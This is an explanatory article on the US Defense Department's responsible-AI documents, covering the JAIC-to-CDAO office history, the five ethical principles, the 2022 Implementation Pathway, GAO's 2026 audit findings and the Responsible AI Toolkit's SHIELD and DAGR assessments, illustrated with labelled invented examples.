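# The Pentagon's publications on responsible AI and AI adoption

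## The offices, their documents and the five ethical principles

Since 2018, the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which runs the country's armed forces, has published strategies, memos and guides on how those forces should build, buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). In these documents, "adoption" means moving AI from trial projects into everyday military work, such as aircraft maintenance and intelligence analysis. "Responsible AI", in the documents of 2021 to 2023, means designing and using AI in line with five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. A January 2026 strategy gave this term another meaning. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

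Most of the documents came from or passed through one central office. It began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), became the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022, and took the name Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The department has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, but its legal name remains the Department of Defense unless Congress changes it.

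### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

Patrick Shanahan, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered the creation of the JAIC on 27 June 2018. According to the law firm Covington (2018), the centre reported to the Chief Information Officer, who oversees the department's networks and computing, and was to coordinate and carry out the department's first AI strategy. In his memo, Shanahan also told the JAIC to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). Its first missions included disaster relief, the health of troops and predicting when equipment would need repair.

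Kathleen Hicks, a later Deputy Secretary, replaced this arrangement with a memo of 8 December 2021. The memo created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, an abbreviation also used for the office), who would report directly to her and whose office began work on 1 February 2022. It brought together the JAIC, the Chief Data Officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. The office behind the Advana data platform joined through a second memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). This was not quite a full merger, because the data officer's staff moved across but a statute still required the data officer to report through the Chief Information Officer.

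A third memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), gave the CDAO the lead on responsible AI policy, in collaboration with the department's research and testing chiefs. The office's formal charter, the Department of Defense's directive *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), came only in November 2024. It placed the officer directly under the Secretary of Defense, put the officer in charge of policy on AI assurance, including the application of the ethical principles, and gave the officer the power to issue formal instructions to the whole department. Carrying out responsible AI in projects remained largely the work of the "components", the department's term for its major parts, such as the military services, combatant commands and defense agencies.

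The CDAO had reported directly to the Secretary for nine months when Steve Feinberg, the new Deputy Secretary, moved it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering on 14 August 2025. The office's announcement (CDAO, 2025) presented the move as a way to accelerate the department's use of AI. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the JAIC, said such a move sends troops a message that is "loud and clear: This isn't a priority." The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had weakened its influence. Congress then ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary.

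Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command, gave the opposite account in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the office no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering software. He also said the move had, if anything, made AI "more prominent". GenAI.mil, a site that gives the department's staff access to generative AI, could support his account, since the CDAO's own timeline lists it after the realignment.

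Mapes is not neutral, and one launch does not show what the office would have achieved without the move. The critics' evidence is also thin, because they argue from rank and a precedent rather than a measured slowdown. They also can't simply blame the move for the office's loss of staff, since MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, reported a wave of departures that began at the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025. Both sides were arguing about the priority and speed of AI in general, so neither argument shows how the move affected the office's work on responsible AI.

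In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, but its programmes and contracts continued as before, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which relays the department's announcement. In research and industry, "superintelligence" usually refers to hypothetical systems that exceed human-level general intelligence. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name does not mean the department has such a system, and it leaves existing AI regulations untouched. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the label more aspirational than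 accurate.

### The publications and who stood behind them

The main publications, in order of date, are these:

- June 2018: the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Patrick Shanahan approved this classified document in the month he set up the JAIC, which then had to carry it out. The public got an unclassified summary on 12 February 2019, as FedScoop reported in *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019).
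- February 2020: the AI Ethical Principles. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted them in a memo dated 21 February, and the department announced them three days later. The JAIC coordinated their implementation.
- September 2020: the *Artificial Intelligence Education Strategy*. The JAIC wrote this one itself, as the catalogue entry for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *2020 Department of Defense artificial intelligence education strategy* (2020) records.
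- May 2021: the memo *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. Hicks signed it. The memo, cited here as Department of Defense (2021), reaffirmed the principles, made the JAIC coordinator of responsible AI policy and set up a Responsible AI Working Council of representatives from across the department.
- June 2022: the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, or "the Pathway", a plan of 64 tasks. The Working Council wrote it and Hicks signed it. Her 2021 memo had set a deadline of 150 days for the final version, so it came almost eight months late.
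- November 2023: the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*. The CDAO issued it, and it superseded both the 2018 AI strategy and a data strategy of 2020, according to GAO.
- November 2023: the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online set of assessments and tools for project teams, which the CDAO released to the public.
- 2024 to 2025: a toolkit for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. CDAO officials told GAO that work on it was among the priorities that kept the Working Council from meeting between late 2024 and August 2025, as Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) relays.
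- January 2026: the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo from the Secretary of Defense.

The central office wrote the education strategy, the 2023 strategy and the toolkits. The ethical principles, the 2021 memo, the Pathway and the 2026 strategy drew their authority from the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary, whose orders apply to every component. The CDAO's 2024 charter gave the office the power to assign duties to other parts of the department through formal instructions, after consulting them, but none of the publications in the list is such an instruction.

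### The five principles

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, to propose ethical principles for AI. The department would decide what to adopt. The board issued its recommendations on 31 October 2019, as Klare (2019) describes in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. The study took 15 months and, according to the board's *AI Principles*, drew on more than 100 experts, two public listening sessions and almost 200 pages of public comments. The board also tried out its draft in a classified session and in a table-top exercise with realistic scenarios.

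Both the board and the department meant the principles to supplement existing law. That law includes the US Constitution, the federal statutes on the armed forces, and the law of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. The basic ideas of the law of war are military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction (between combatants and civilians) and honour. If the department adds AI to a weapon, the weapon must still pass the usual legal review, which covers questions such as whether it is inherently indiscriminate. The principles add duties that concern the AI itself. They cover business software as well as combat systems, so they also apply where the law of war often does not.

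The five principles are worded generally, so it helps to apply them to a simple example, software that flags vehicles in drone images. This is close to real practice. Maven, a flagship AI project that the department started in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (Associated Press, 2020) mentions systems that look for targets in aerial imagery. The definitions below come from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, and the applications are illustrations.

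The first principle, "responsible", requires staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and holds them responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. For example, if software flagged a truck in an image, an analyst would check the image before passing it on, and an officer who acted on it could not blame the software. The principle sets no fixed amount of checking, because what is "appropriate" depends on the situation, and no explicit rule requires a person to approve every flag.

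The "equitable" principle requires the department to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities." If developers trained the software mostly on pictures from one desert region, for example, it might mistake another country's minibuses for military trucks. The developers would have to look for such errors and reduce them, though "minimize" implies that some will remain.

The "traceable" principle requires the relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. The methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation must be open to audit. For the drone software, engineers would keep a record of the training images and each version of the program. Analysts would know how to interpret a confidence score of 80 per cent, including its limits. After a mistake, an investigator could work out which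 version had flagged the vehicle.

The department calls an AI capability "reliable" if it has "explicit, well-defined uses" and is tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. For example, a team might define the use as finding vehicles in daylight from a certain range of heights. Daylight tests would not show whether the capability works on night images, so a unit that wanted to fly at night would need new tests. A software update would also need testing.

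The last principle, "governable", requires the department to design AI to do its intended job, to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and to let people disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If snow cover led the software to flag sheds as trucks, a warning should reveal the problem, and the operators should be able to switch the function off and go back to searching the images by eye.

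The adopted text differs from the board's proposal in ways that matter for such a system. On balance, its commitments are firmer in form but somewhat less specific about harm. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI as well as its development, deployment and use, but the department left out "outcomes". The department promised to "minimize" bias, where the board had asked for steps to "avoid" bias that would inadvertently harm people. The board's proposal on shutting systems down covered "human or automated" deactivation and singled out "escalatory" behaviour, meaning behaviour that could widen a conflict. The department dropped both details. It also changed "should" to "will" throughout and extended the duty to understand a system from technical experts to "relevant personnel".

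*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also questioned whether the department needs its own vocabulary. It judged only "responsible" and "traceable" to be specific to the military, and recommended adapting the other three terms to those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that sets technical standards. "Governable", for example, would become "safe". The department kept its five terms, and the 2024 charter still required the CDAO to apply them.

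### The website after the renaming

In November 2026 the office's website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil. The department said all public resources were now in one place there. Vincent reported that over the following weeks the office took down basic information about its current priorities and organisation. Its leadership page then named only two people: Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, and Mapes. An earlier version of the CDAO site had named nine, including the director of the Maven programme and the deputy for policy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. Savan Kong, a former senior official at the department, told Vincent that new teams often reorganise, but that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail."

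The policy documents had become less prominent before the renaming. In August 2026 the menu above the CDAO's *Newsroom* had pages on leadership, news, careers and Tradewinds, the office's contracting marketplace, but none for strategies or guidance. The older texts have been available on other government sites. The Defense Technical Information Center holds the Department of Defense summary of the 2018 strategy, and the catalogue entry for the education strategy gives a permanent Government Publishing Office link. The Pentagon's media server has carried the 2021 memo and the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022). The announcement of the ethical principles was still on the department's main site in August 2026, under a notice that it belongs to a historical collection and may be out of date.

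## Responsible AI as a route to trust: the 2022 Pathway and its results

The five principles describe the qualities military AI should have but do not specify who must do what to produce them. The department tried to assign that work in the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Hicks signed in June 2022. According to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'*, the "long-awaited" plan ran to 47 pages and covered the design, development and use of AI systems.

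The Pathway treats responsible AI, in GAO's summary, as a "dynamic approach" to designing, developing, deploying and using AI that puts the ethical principles into practice and so makes the systems more trustworthy. The announcement of the plan, CDAO's *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), lists mostly fairly ordinary measures: ethical guidelines, testing standards, accountability checks, guidance on employing the systems, work on how people and machines fit together, and safety. CDAO also wrote there that the approach "ensures the safety of our systems". That promises more than the definition does, and good practice can only make accidents less likely, not rule them out.

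The department's "desired end state" for responsible AI was the trust of the troops and commanders who would use the systems, of the American public, and of the allies who would fight alongside US forces.

### The argument from trust to speed

The case for the Pathway was practical as well as moral. The department's leaders wanted more AI in use, and sooner. The U.S. Department of Defense (2022) wrote that the plan "helps to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy" and lets the department move faster. In steps, the argument is this:

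1. Troops and commanders will not use AI effectively, and the public will not support its use, unless they trust it.
2. Testing, training and oversight produce trust that is justified.
3. Therefore, responsible practice speeds up adoption.

Besides these two premises, the department's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that testing, training and oversight save more time, by removing hesitation, than they take.

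The first premise is plausible if one reads "effectively" strictly. An analyst ordered to use the software that flags vehicles in drone images would do so whether or not she trusted it. But if she distrusted it, she might search every image again by eye, and the software would save her no work. Distrust seems less likely to keep the software out of use altogether, because soldiers follow orders and people often rely on unreliable tools. The claim about the public is separate, and polling could test it. The department gave no figures for either claim in the statement of its end state that FCW quoted. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, stated the underlying idea as a conviction, saying of advanced technology and American values that "we don't believe that we need to choose between them".

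The department was more careful about the second premise than its slogans suggest. Its stated goal for operators was "justified confidence", meaning confidence that matches how well a system works. Testing and training are sensible ways to get there, since an operator who knows the test results and how to read them can tell when to rely on the software. But test results can also lower confidence. If they showed that the drone software missed half the trucks in snow, a sensible commander would use it less in winter. Good testing can therefore slow or stop the adoption of bad systems as well as speed up the adoption of good ones, but the department mentions only the faster adoption in its argument.

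The implicit assumption about time is the weakest part of the argument. One of the Pathway's tasks was to consider an ethics review for warfighting systems, and the department told the officials in charge to examine how it might affect "development and fielding timelines". The department evidently thought that a safeguard could cause delay. A defender could reply that a short delay early on prevents a long one later, since units may refuse the successors of a badly tested system that fails in the field. That may well be true of some systems, but showing it for the department as a whole would require comparing how quickly units adopted well-tested and poorly tested systems, and how often they later dropped them.

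### The six tenets

The department sorted the work under six headings, which it called "foundational tenets". Hicks had set them out in her 2021 memo, and the Pathway gave each one a goal. Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, summarised the goals and main topics:

- Governance: offices and procedures for continuous oversight of how the department uses AI, with ways for users and developers to report concerns.
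- Warfighter trust: training for operators, and testing before and during use, so that their confidence in a system is justified.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: care in developing and buying AI, including assessments of bias and other risks and plans for reducing them.
- Requirements validation: checks that a system meets a real military need and that its formal requirements, the statements of what it must do, cover the relevant risks in a testable way.
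- Responsible AI ecosystem: shared tools and a shared understanding of good practice, within the department and with others working on ethics and safety in defence.
- AI workforce: enough knowledge among everyone who works on AI, with a way to track expertise, and ethics training modelled on the department's cyber awareness course.

The tenets describe the organisation rather than the machine, as the ethical principles do. "Reliable" is a principle that applies to the drone software. The second tenet concerns the testers who would establish whether the software is reliable and the analysts who would have to understand the results. One task under that tenet called for guidance on turning principles into "testable conjectures". For the drone software, one such conjecture might be that it finds nine out of ten trucks in daylight from a given height.

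### How the 64 lines of effort assign work

Each line of effort is a numbered task. In 1.4.1, for instance, the first digit stands for the governance tenet, the second for a group of tasks on warfighting systems, and the third for the task itself. For each task, the department named a responsible office, and that office had to coordinate the others involved. The CDAO led many of the department-wide tasks, especially those that involved building tools. The components led others and had to find the people and resources themselves.

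The department left many deadlines to the offices responsible but set some itself. The components' responsible AI leads had six months from the plan's approval to report significant barriers, such as missing software or hardware. They also had to report exemplary uses of AI at least once a year, including how systems had failed.

The tasks vary considerably in how much they demand. Task 1.1.1 required the CDAO to "fully staff" its responsible AI office with experts in technology, policy, acquisition, workforce and governance. The text doesn't specify how many posts, but once the department had authorised a number, anyone could check whether the office had filled them. Task 2.1.2 was also concrete, requiring the CDAO to work with the department's research and testing chiefs to build or buy tools for testing AI. The tools had to include guidance for project managers, templates for test plans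 and a library of measures, including measures of trustworthiness.

Task 1.1.3 matters most for the argument about trust and speed. It required the CDAO to develop measures of how far the department had adopted responsible AI, including progress on the individual tasks, and to report the results to its governing council. Counting finished tasks was therefore meant to be one part of the measurement, alongside some measure of whether projects had changed how they worked.

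Two other tasks require less than they first appear to. Under 1.1.6, the components' leads had to identify ways for users and developers to report concerns about the ethical principles, and to make sure people knew about these channels. An analyst who noticed the drone software mistaking minibuses for military trucks would then know how to report it. Her concern would contribute to the yearly report to the CDAO, but the task set no deadline for an answer and did not name anyone to investigate.

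Task 1.4.1, the ethics review already mentioned, required the CDAO only to "explore" whether the department needed such a procedure for warfighting systems. The office had to work with the military departments, the policy office and the department's lawyers, look for gaps in the existing reviews, and make a recommendation to the Deputy Secretary. A recommendation against any new review would also have completed the task. A companion task, 1.4.2, was firmer and required the policy office to add guidance on the ethical principles to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

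The Responsible AI Working Council was supposed to coordinate this work. Hicks had created it in 2021 to draft the plan, and the Pathway made it permanent. Each member organisation had to appoint a responsible AI lead, who would report progress and obstacles to the Working Council. Problems could then go to the CDAO's governing council, a body at the level of four-star generals and admirals, and if necessary to the Deputy Secretary. The U.S. Department of Defense also told the Working Council to formalise its role in a charter, which the CDAO would approve.

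### Early work and early reactions

Diane Staheli, the CDAO's responsible AI chief, led the plan's implementation, with guidance from Jane Pinelis, who oversaw both the responsible AI and the testing divisions. CDAO officials later told GAO that appointing the components' leads was among the first tasks completed. In an interview published by the CDAO, Staheli said her team was using GameChanger, a tool on the Advana data platform, to collect data for an inventory of the department's AI activities (task 1.2.4). The team was also working with Tradewind, the office's contracting venture, on the acquisition tasks, and aimed to have a first usable set of responsible AI tools within a year. The CDAO later described the resulting Toolkit as the "cornerstone" of the Pathway.

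Carol Smith, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, presented the plan favourably in 2022. She stressed its breadth, from ethical guidelines to testing standards, and clarified its "equitable" principle, one of its vaguer ideas. She said that all AI systems have some bias because people collect the data and build the system for a reason, and that some of that bias is useful. For example, software built to find trucks should favour trucks. In her view, the aim is therefore to reduce bias that is unintended, unwanted or harmful, and "complete objectivity is misleading" as a goal. Her reading of the principle is helpful, but her support is not independent evidence of the plan's quality. The department funds her institute, which was also helping the CDAO with several pieces of work, and her slides described the institute as a partner in the "journey to trust".

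Later critics have mostly faulted the plan's execution. GAO, the most important critic, accepts the department's basic reasoning. It wrote in 2026 that the department must develop AI responsibly "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt it", which is close to the Pathway's argument.

### GAO's survey of ten projects

A Senate report on the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2025 called for a GAO review. GAO began the audit in September 2024 and published its review on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten components about one AI use case each: the department's five military services, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and two intelligence agencies, one of which specialises in maps and imagery. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some independence.

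The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Governance | All ten had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Operational risks | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
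| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Requirements that match the responsible AI tenets | Four said their case had none |

The components had made more progress on setting up committees than on checking particular systems. Almost all had an oversight body or were creating one, but four offices had not identified operational risks in the project they chose or were asked to discuss. The checks matter more to the Pathway's argument, because an analyst's confidence in the drone software depends on whether someone monitors its errors after deployment, and a committee helps her only if it ensures that this monitoring takes place.

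GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common these gaps are across the department, where officials thought their count of several hundred AI uses was probably too low. The components also reported on themselves, and a reply of "don't know" about monitoring might mean either neglect or that the project was still too new for anyone to have decided. The survey closed on the day the department moved the CDAO under the research and engineering chief, so it doesn't cover the effects of that move.

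Some of the written replies are more informative than the totals. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, a serious limit for a military that does much of its work on them. An Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data, algorithms or other characteristics. That is a problem for the "traceable" principle, and better staffing at the CDAO alone would not solve it. The department would also have to get access from the companies, most naturally through its contracts.

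### Unfinished tasks and empty posts

According to the CDAO's own records, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed the plan. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that the department had aimed to complete 56 per cent by fiscal 2024, 76 per cent by fiscal 2025 and 84 per cent by fiscal 2026. The 35 finished tasks come to just under 55 per cent, which is 14 tasks short of the 2025 target and still one short of the 2024 target, some 18 months after that deadline. The 2026 deadline, at the end of September, had not yet arrived.

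These percentages are a crude measure of progress. An unfinished task may be nearly done, a finished one may have changed little, and appointing a lead counts for as much as completing a set of testing tools. This is why task 1.1.3 called for broader measures. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO had tracked task completion but had not developed measures of responsible AI itself. Without them, the department could not show that its safeguards had made anyone trust AI more or adopt it sooner. The Pathway's central claim therefore remained untested four years later.

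A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist and specialists in systems engineering and programme management. By February 2026 the division had filled three. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the same figure. The division was therefore not fully staffed, whatever the formal status of task 1.1.1 in the CDAO's records.

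CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office restructured after its move in August 2025. That doesn't explain why the division, which had been authorised ten posts since 2023, already had so few people, though the wider departures from the CDAO in 2025 are an obvious possible cause. The division was the part of the office whose main job was responsible AI, but other parts also had a role. The Policy Branch was using "sandboxes", joint exercises between agencies that compare uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and risks, and another branch planned to collect lessons from across the department.

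### The council that stopped meeting

The CDAO explained the Working Council's long gap in meetings, which ended in August 2025, by saying that work on the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks had taken priority. This explanation has some merit, because both projects were about using AI responsibly and a small staff can't do everything. But neither project could replace the council's role of letting the components solve problems together.

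Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into difficulties that "would have benefited from collaboration". Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway. Air Force officials were building their own governance structure and struggled to find out what other components were doing. These complaints are modest. They show that the gap hampered the work the council existed to coordinate, but not that an unsafe system went into service because the council was idle.

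The council has met again since August 2025, but it still had no charter when GAO reported. No document set out its members' duties or how often they should meet, and GAO judged that it was "at risk of lapsing again". In June 2022, the department had told the council to get a charter. A charter would have made a missed meeting a visible breach of a rule, though officials could still have ignored it.

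GAO's two recommendations address issues the Pathway had already covered. GAO asked the department to have the CDAO issue a charter for the council, with roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and address the workforce needs of the Responsible AI Division. The department agreed to both by email. EconoTimes reported later in October that both were still open and that GAO had set no completion date.

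The department's record on an earlier recommendation suggests that agreement may not bring quick results. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, because it is hard to know what expertise is missing until that is done. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it said it planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 but needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO's older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO's October report suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

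## The Responsible AI Toolkit: how a project is assessed

The Pathway gave tasks to offices, but project teams still needed to know what to check in their own software. To help them, the CDAO offered the Responsible AI Toolkit, a website of questions, worksheets and links to software. It went public on 14 November 2023, a couple of months after its release inside the department, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023). The CDAO's Responsible AI Division built it with the Working Council and outside experts, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit*. They drew on earlier guides, including worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

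The full assessment has well over a hundred questions and instructions. Users can export their answers as a file and filter the questions and instructions by job, so that a programme manager and a data scientist see different lists. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, acknowledged that existing assessments "can overwhelm a small team". A shorter "LITE" version therefore covers only the most critical items, which the CDAO calls "gates". A team should settle these before it moves to the next stage of development.

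### Statements of concern

Much of the method depends on the "statement of concern", a sentence or two about something that might go wrong or an opportunity to improve the system. For each one, the team estimates the likelihood and impact, sets a priority and proposes a mitigation (a way to reduce the risk). The team also chooses a metric (what to measure), a benchmark (the value that counts as success) and a way to monitor the problem once the system is in use.

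The CDAO's *Examples of Statements of Concern* lists the concern that a project might accidentally disclose sensitive data about people. It suggests measuring the risk of someone identifying them with tracking software, and its mitigations include encryption and removing identifying details. Most of the other examples list mitigations but no measurement, and some mitigations only restate the concern as a task. For the concern that attackers will exploit weaknesses in a system's architecture, the first suggestion is to "evaluate architecture vulnerabilities". Teams have to supply the numbers themselves, though the CDAO promised more guidance on benchmarks in later versions.

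### The six SHIELD steps in an invented example

The assessment is called SHIELD, after the first letters of its six steps. The following example and its figures are invented. An air force team wants a model that predicts failures in aircraft parts from sensor readings and maintenance records. The model will serve two types of aircraft, one common and one rare.

The first step is *Set Foundations*. According to the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, teams review similar projects, find the laws and policies that apply, and name the senior people accountable for the risks. One sample question is "Have you identified the bounds of responsible/intended uses for the system?" The team answers that the model only advises and a mechanic decides whether to replace a part. This step mainly supports the "responsible" principle, because it establishes who is accountable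 for what.

In *Hone Operationalizations*, a team turns general aims into things it can measure. Here the CDAO asks, "Could certain classes or populations have been undersampled?" The team finds that few of its records come from the rare aircraft, and writes a statement of concern that the model may miss faults on that type. The team's metric is the share of real faults that the model predicts, and its benchmark is 95 per cent for each aircraft type.

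In a first test, the model finds 97 per cent of faults on the common aircraft and 82 per cent on the rare one. If the test contained 900 faults on the common type and 100 on the rare type, the model would have found 873 and 82 of them, or 95.5 per cent overall, which is above the benchmark. A team that looked only at the total would approve a model that misses almost one in five faults on the rare aircraft. Measuring each group separately serves the "equitable" principle. The team also needs a metric for false alarms, since a model could find every fault by flagging every part.

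In *Improve & Innovate*, the team tries to fix the problems it has found. It collects more records from the rare aircraft, retrains the model and adds a tool that warns mechanics when a sensor reading is unlike anything in the training data. The CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* links such tools to the "governable" principle, because they help a system detect unintended consequences. If a company built the model, the team should also check whether the contract gives the team the access it needs to audit the model and whether the budget covers retraining.

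*Evaluate Status* covers testing, first of the system and its parts and then in real working conditions. The CDAO asks whether teams have tested for hostile attacks, human error and "drift", a change in the data or the model over time. Suppose the retrained model finds 91 per cent of faults on the rare aircraft. That is better but still too low, so the team uses the model only on the common aircraft, and mechanics keep inspecting the rare type on the old schedule. The "reliable" principle allows teams to narrow a system's use in this way.

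The fifth step, *Log for Traceability*, serves the principle of traceability. The team records its data sources, each version of the model, all test results, the decision to exclude the rare aircraft and who approved it. It also sets up a way to report failures. The CDAO's questions for this step include "What protections exist for whistleblowers?"

*Detect via Continuous Monitoring* begins once mechanics start using the model. Each month the team compares the predictions with the faults mechanics find. The comparison works only if mechanics also inspect some parts the model did not flag, because otherwise nobody would discover the faults it missed. If the common aircraft got new engines and the score fell below 95 per cent, the team could switch the model off or return to an older version, as the "governable" principle requires. Under the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, teams also plan for the system's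 retirement and share lessons and near misses with other projects.

### DAGR and the tools list

A team could use the CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* to decide which concerns matter most. The guide sorts risks into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. It recommends dealing with problems in the data first, since bad data undermine everything built on them.

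The team then scores each risk by probability and consequence, with four levels of each. In the CDAO's example, a "likely" event with "extreme" consequences scores 12. A mitigation that makes it "very unlikely" lowers the score to 4. The team adds up the scores for each factor, then checks both the individual scores and the totals against limits that the project's stakeholders have set. For example, the limits might require every risk to score below 6 and every factor to total below 30. If one AI system depends on another, it takes on part of the other's score. A system with a social total of 7 and a 30 per cent influence on a second system would add 2.1 to the second system's social total.

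These figures are less exact than they look. "Very unlikely" covers any probability up to about 20 per cent, so the first version of the parts model, with its 18 per cent chance of missing any given fault on the rare aircraft, would fall in the lowest band. But if the rare aircraft had ten faults a year, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86 per cent, which counts as "very likely". A team could therefore move the same model from the lowest band to the highest by rewording the risk. Adding up scores also gives a worse total to a team that searches harder and lists more risks.

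DAGR is more useful as a prompt for discussion, and the CDAO mostly presents it that way. The guide is voluntary, and its questions are "not intended to serve as go/no-go criteria".

The questions also link to about 70 tools, mostly open-source software for tasks such as finding bias in data or explaining a model's output. The CDAO's *RAI Tools List* presents them as illustrations, without endorsing or approving them, and staff still need normal approval before installing one. The CDAO planned to replace many of them with tools built or bought for the department.

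### Who has to use it, and who can stop a project

The CDAO calls the Toolkit "currently a voluntary document and process" with no legal or policy authority of its own. Project teams answer the questions about their own work. For each item, the CDAO indicates which roles do the work and which give final approval, but the Toolkit doesn't provide for an outside examiner. Johnson and Hanna call even the gates "recommended considerations". The team in the example could leave the 82 per cent as it was and continue without breaking any of the Toolkit's rules.

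Other reviewers can stop a project, however. An Authorizing Official must approve a system before deployment. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires senior reviews before formal development and before fielding, and projects must show plans to follow the ethical principles and the Pathway. A team can use its Toolkit records as evidence in these reviews, and a reviewer who saw a poor result in them could refuse approval. But this safeguard depends on the team having done the assessment and recorded the result honestly.

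There is a reasonable case for keeping the Toolkit voluntary. A compulsory list of questions that suited weapons would be excessive for an office chatbot, and people who must fill in a form to get approval have a reason to write whatever will get it approved. The drawback is that careless teams, which need the questions most, are probably the most likely to skip them.

### Evidence of use and outside reactions

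Officials have recommended the Toolkit. The DoD CIO's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* tells readers to use the Toolkit alongside the department's cybersecurity guidance. In February 2026 the CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* still asked organisations whether they were "effectively leveraging" the Toolkit.

Evidence that projects have completed the assessment is much harder to find. In February 2024 Johnson and Hanna reported a version for NATO but listed wider pilots and mock reviews as future work. Six months later Brooks, in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, again listed pilots among the next steps. All three presenters promised that the Toolkit would allow "empirical tracking" of how responsible AI affects mission success, the kind of evidence needed to support the Pathway's argument, but they gave no results. Johnson (2025) still argued that trust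 "catalyzes adoption", and presented the Toolkit together with a new AI Assurance Portal.

Two of the replies to GAO's survey point to practical obstacles. In one, the Marine Corps respondent complained that responsible AI tools were missing in the classified environment. This is consistent with the CDAO's statement that the Toolkit is available at "IL2 and IL5", because both levels cover only unclassified information. Impact levels are the department's grades for how sensitive the information in a cloud service may be. IL2 is for public and other low-risk information, IL5 is for the most sensitive unclassified information, and secret material needs IL6. A team on a secret project could read the public questions and answer them in its own files, but it could not enter classified answers into an IL5 website. Johnson and Hanna had listed versions for classified networks among their plans in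 2024.

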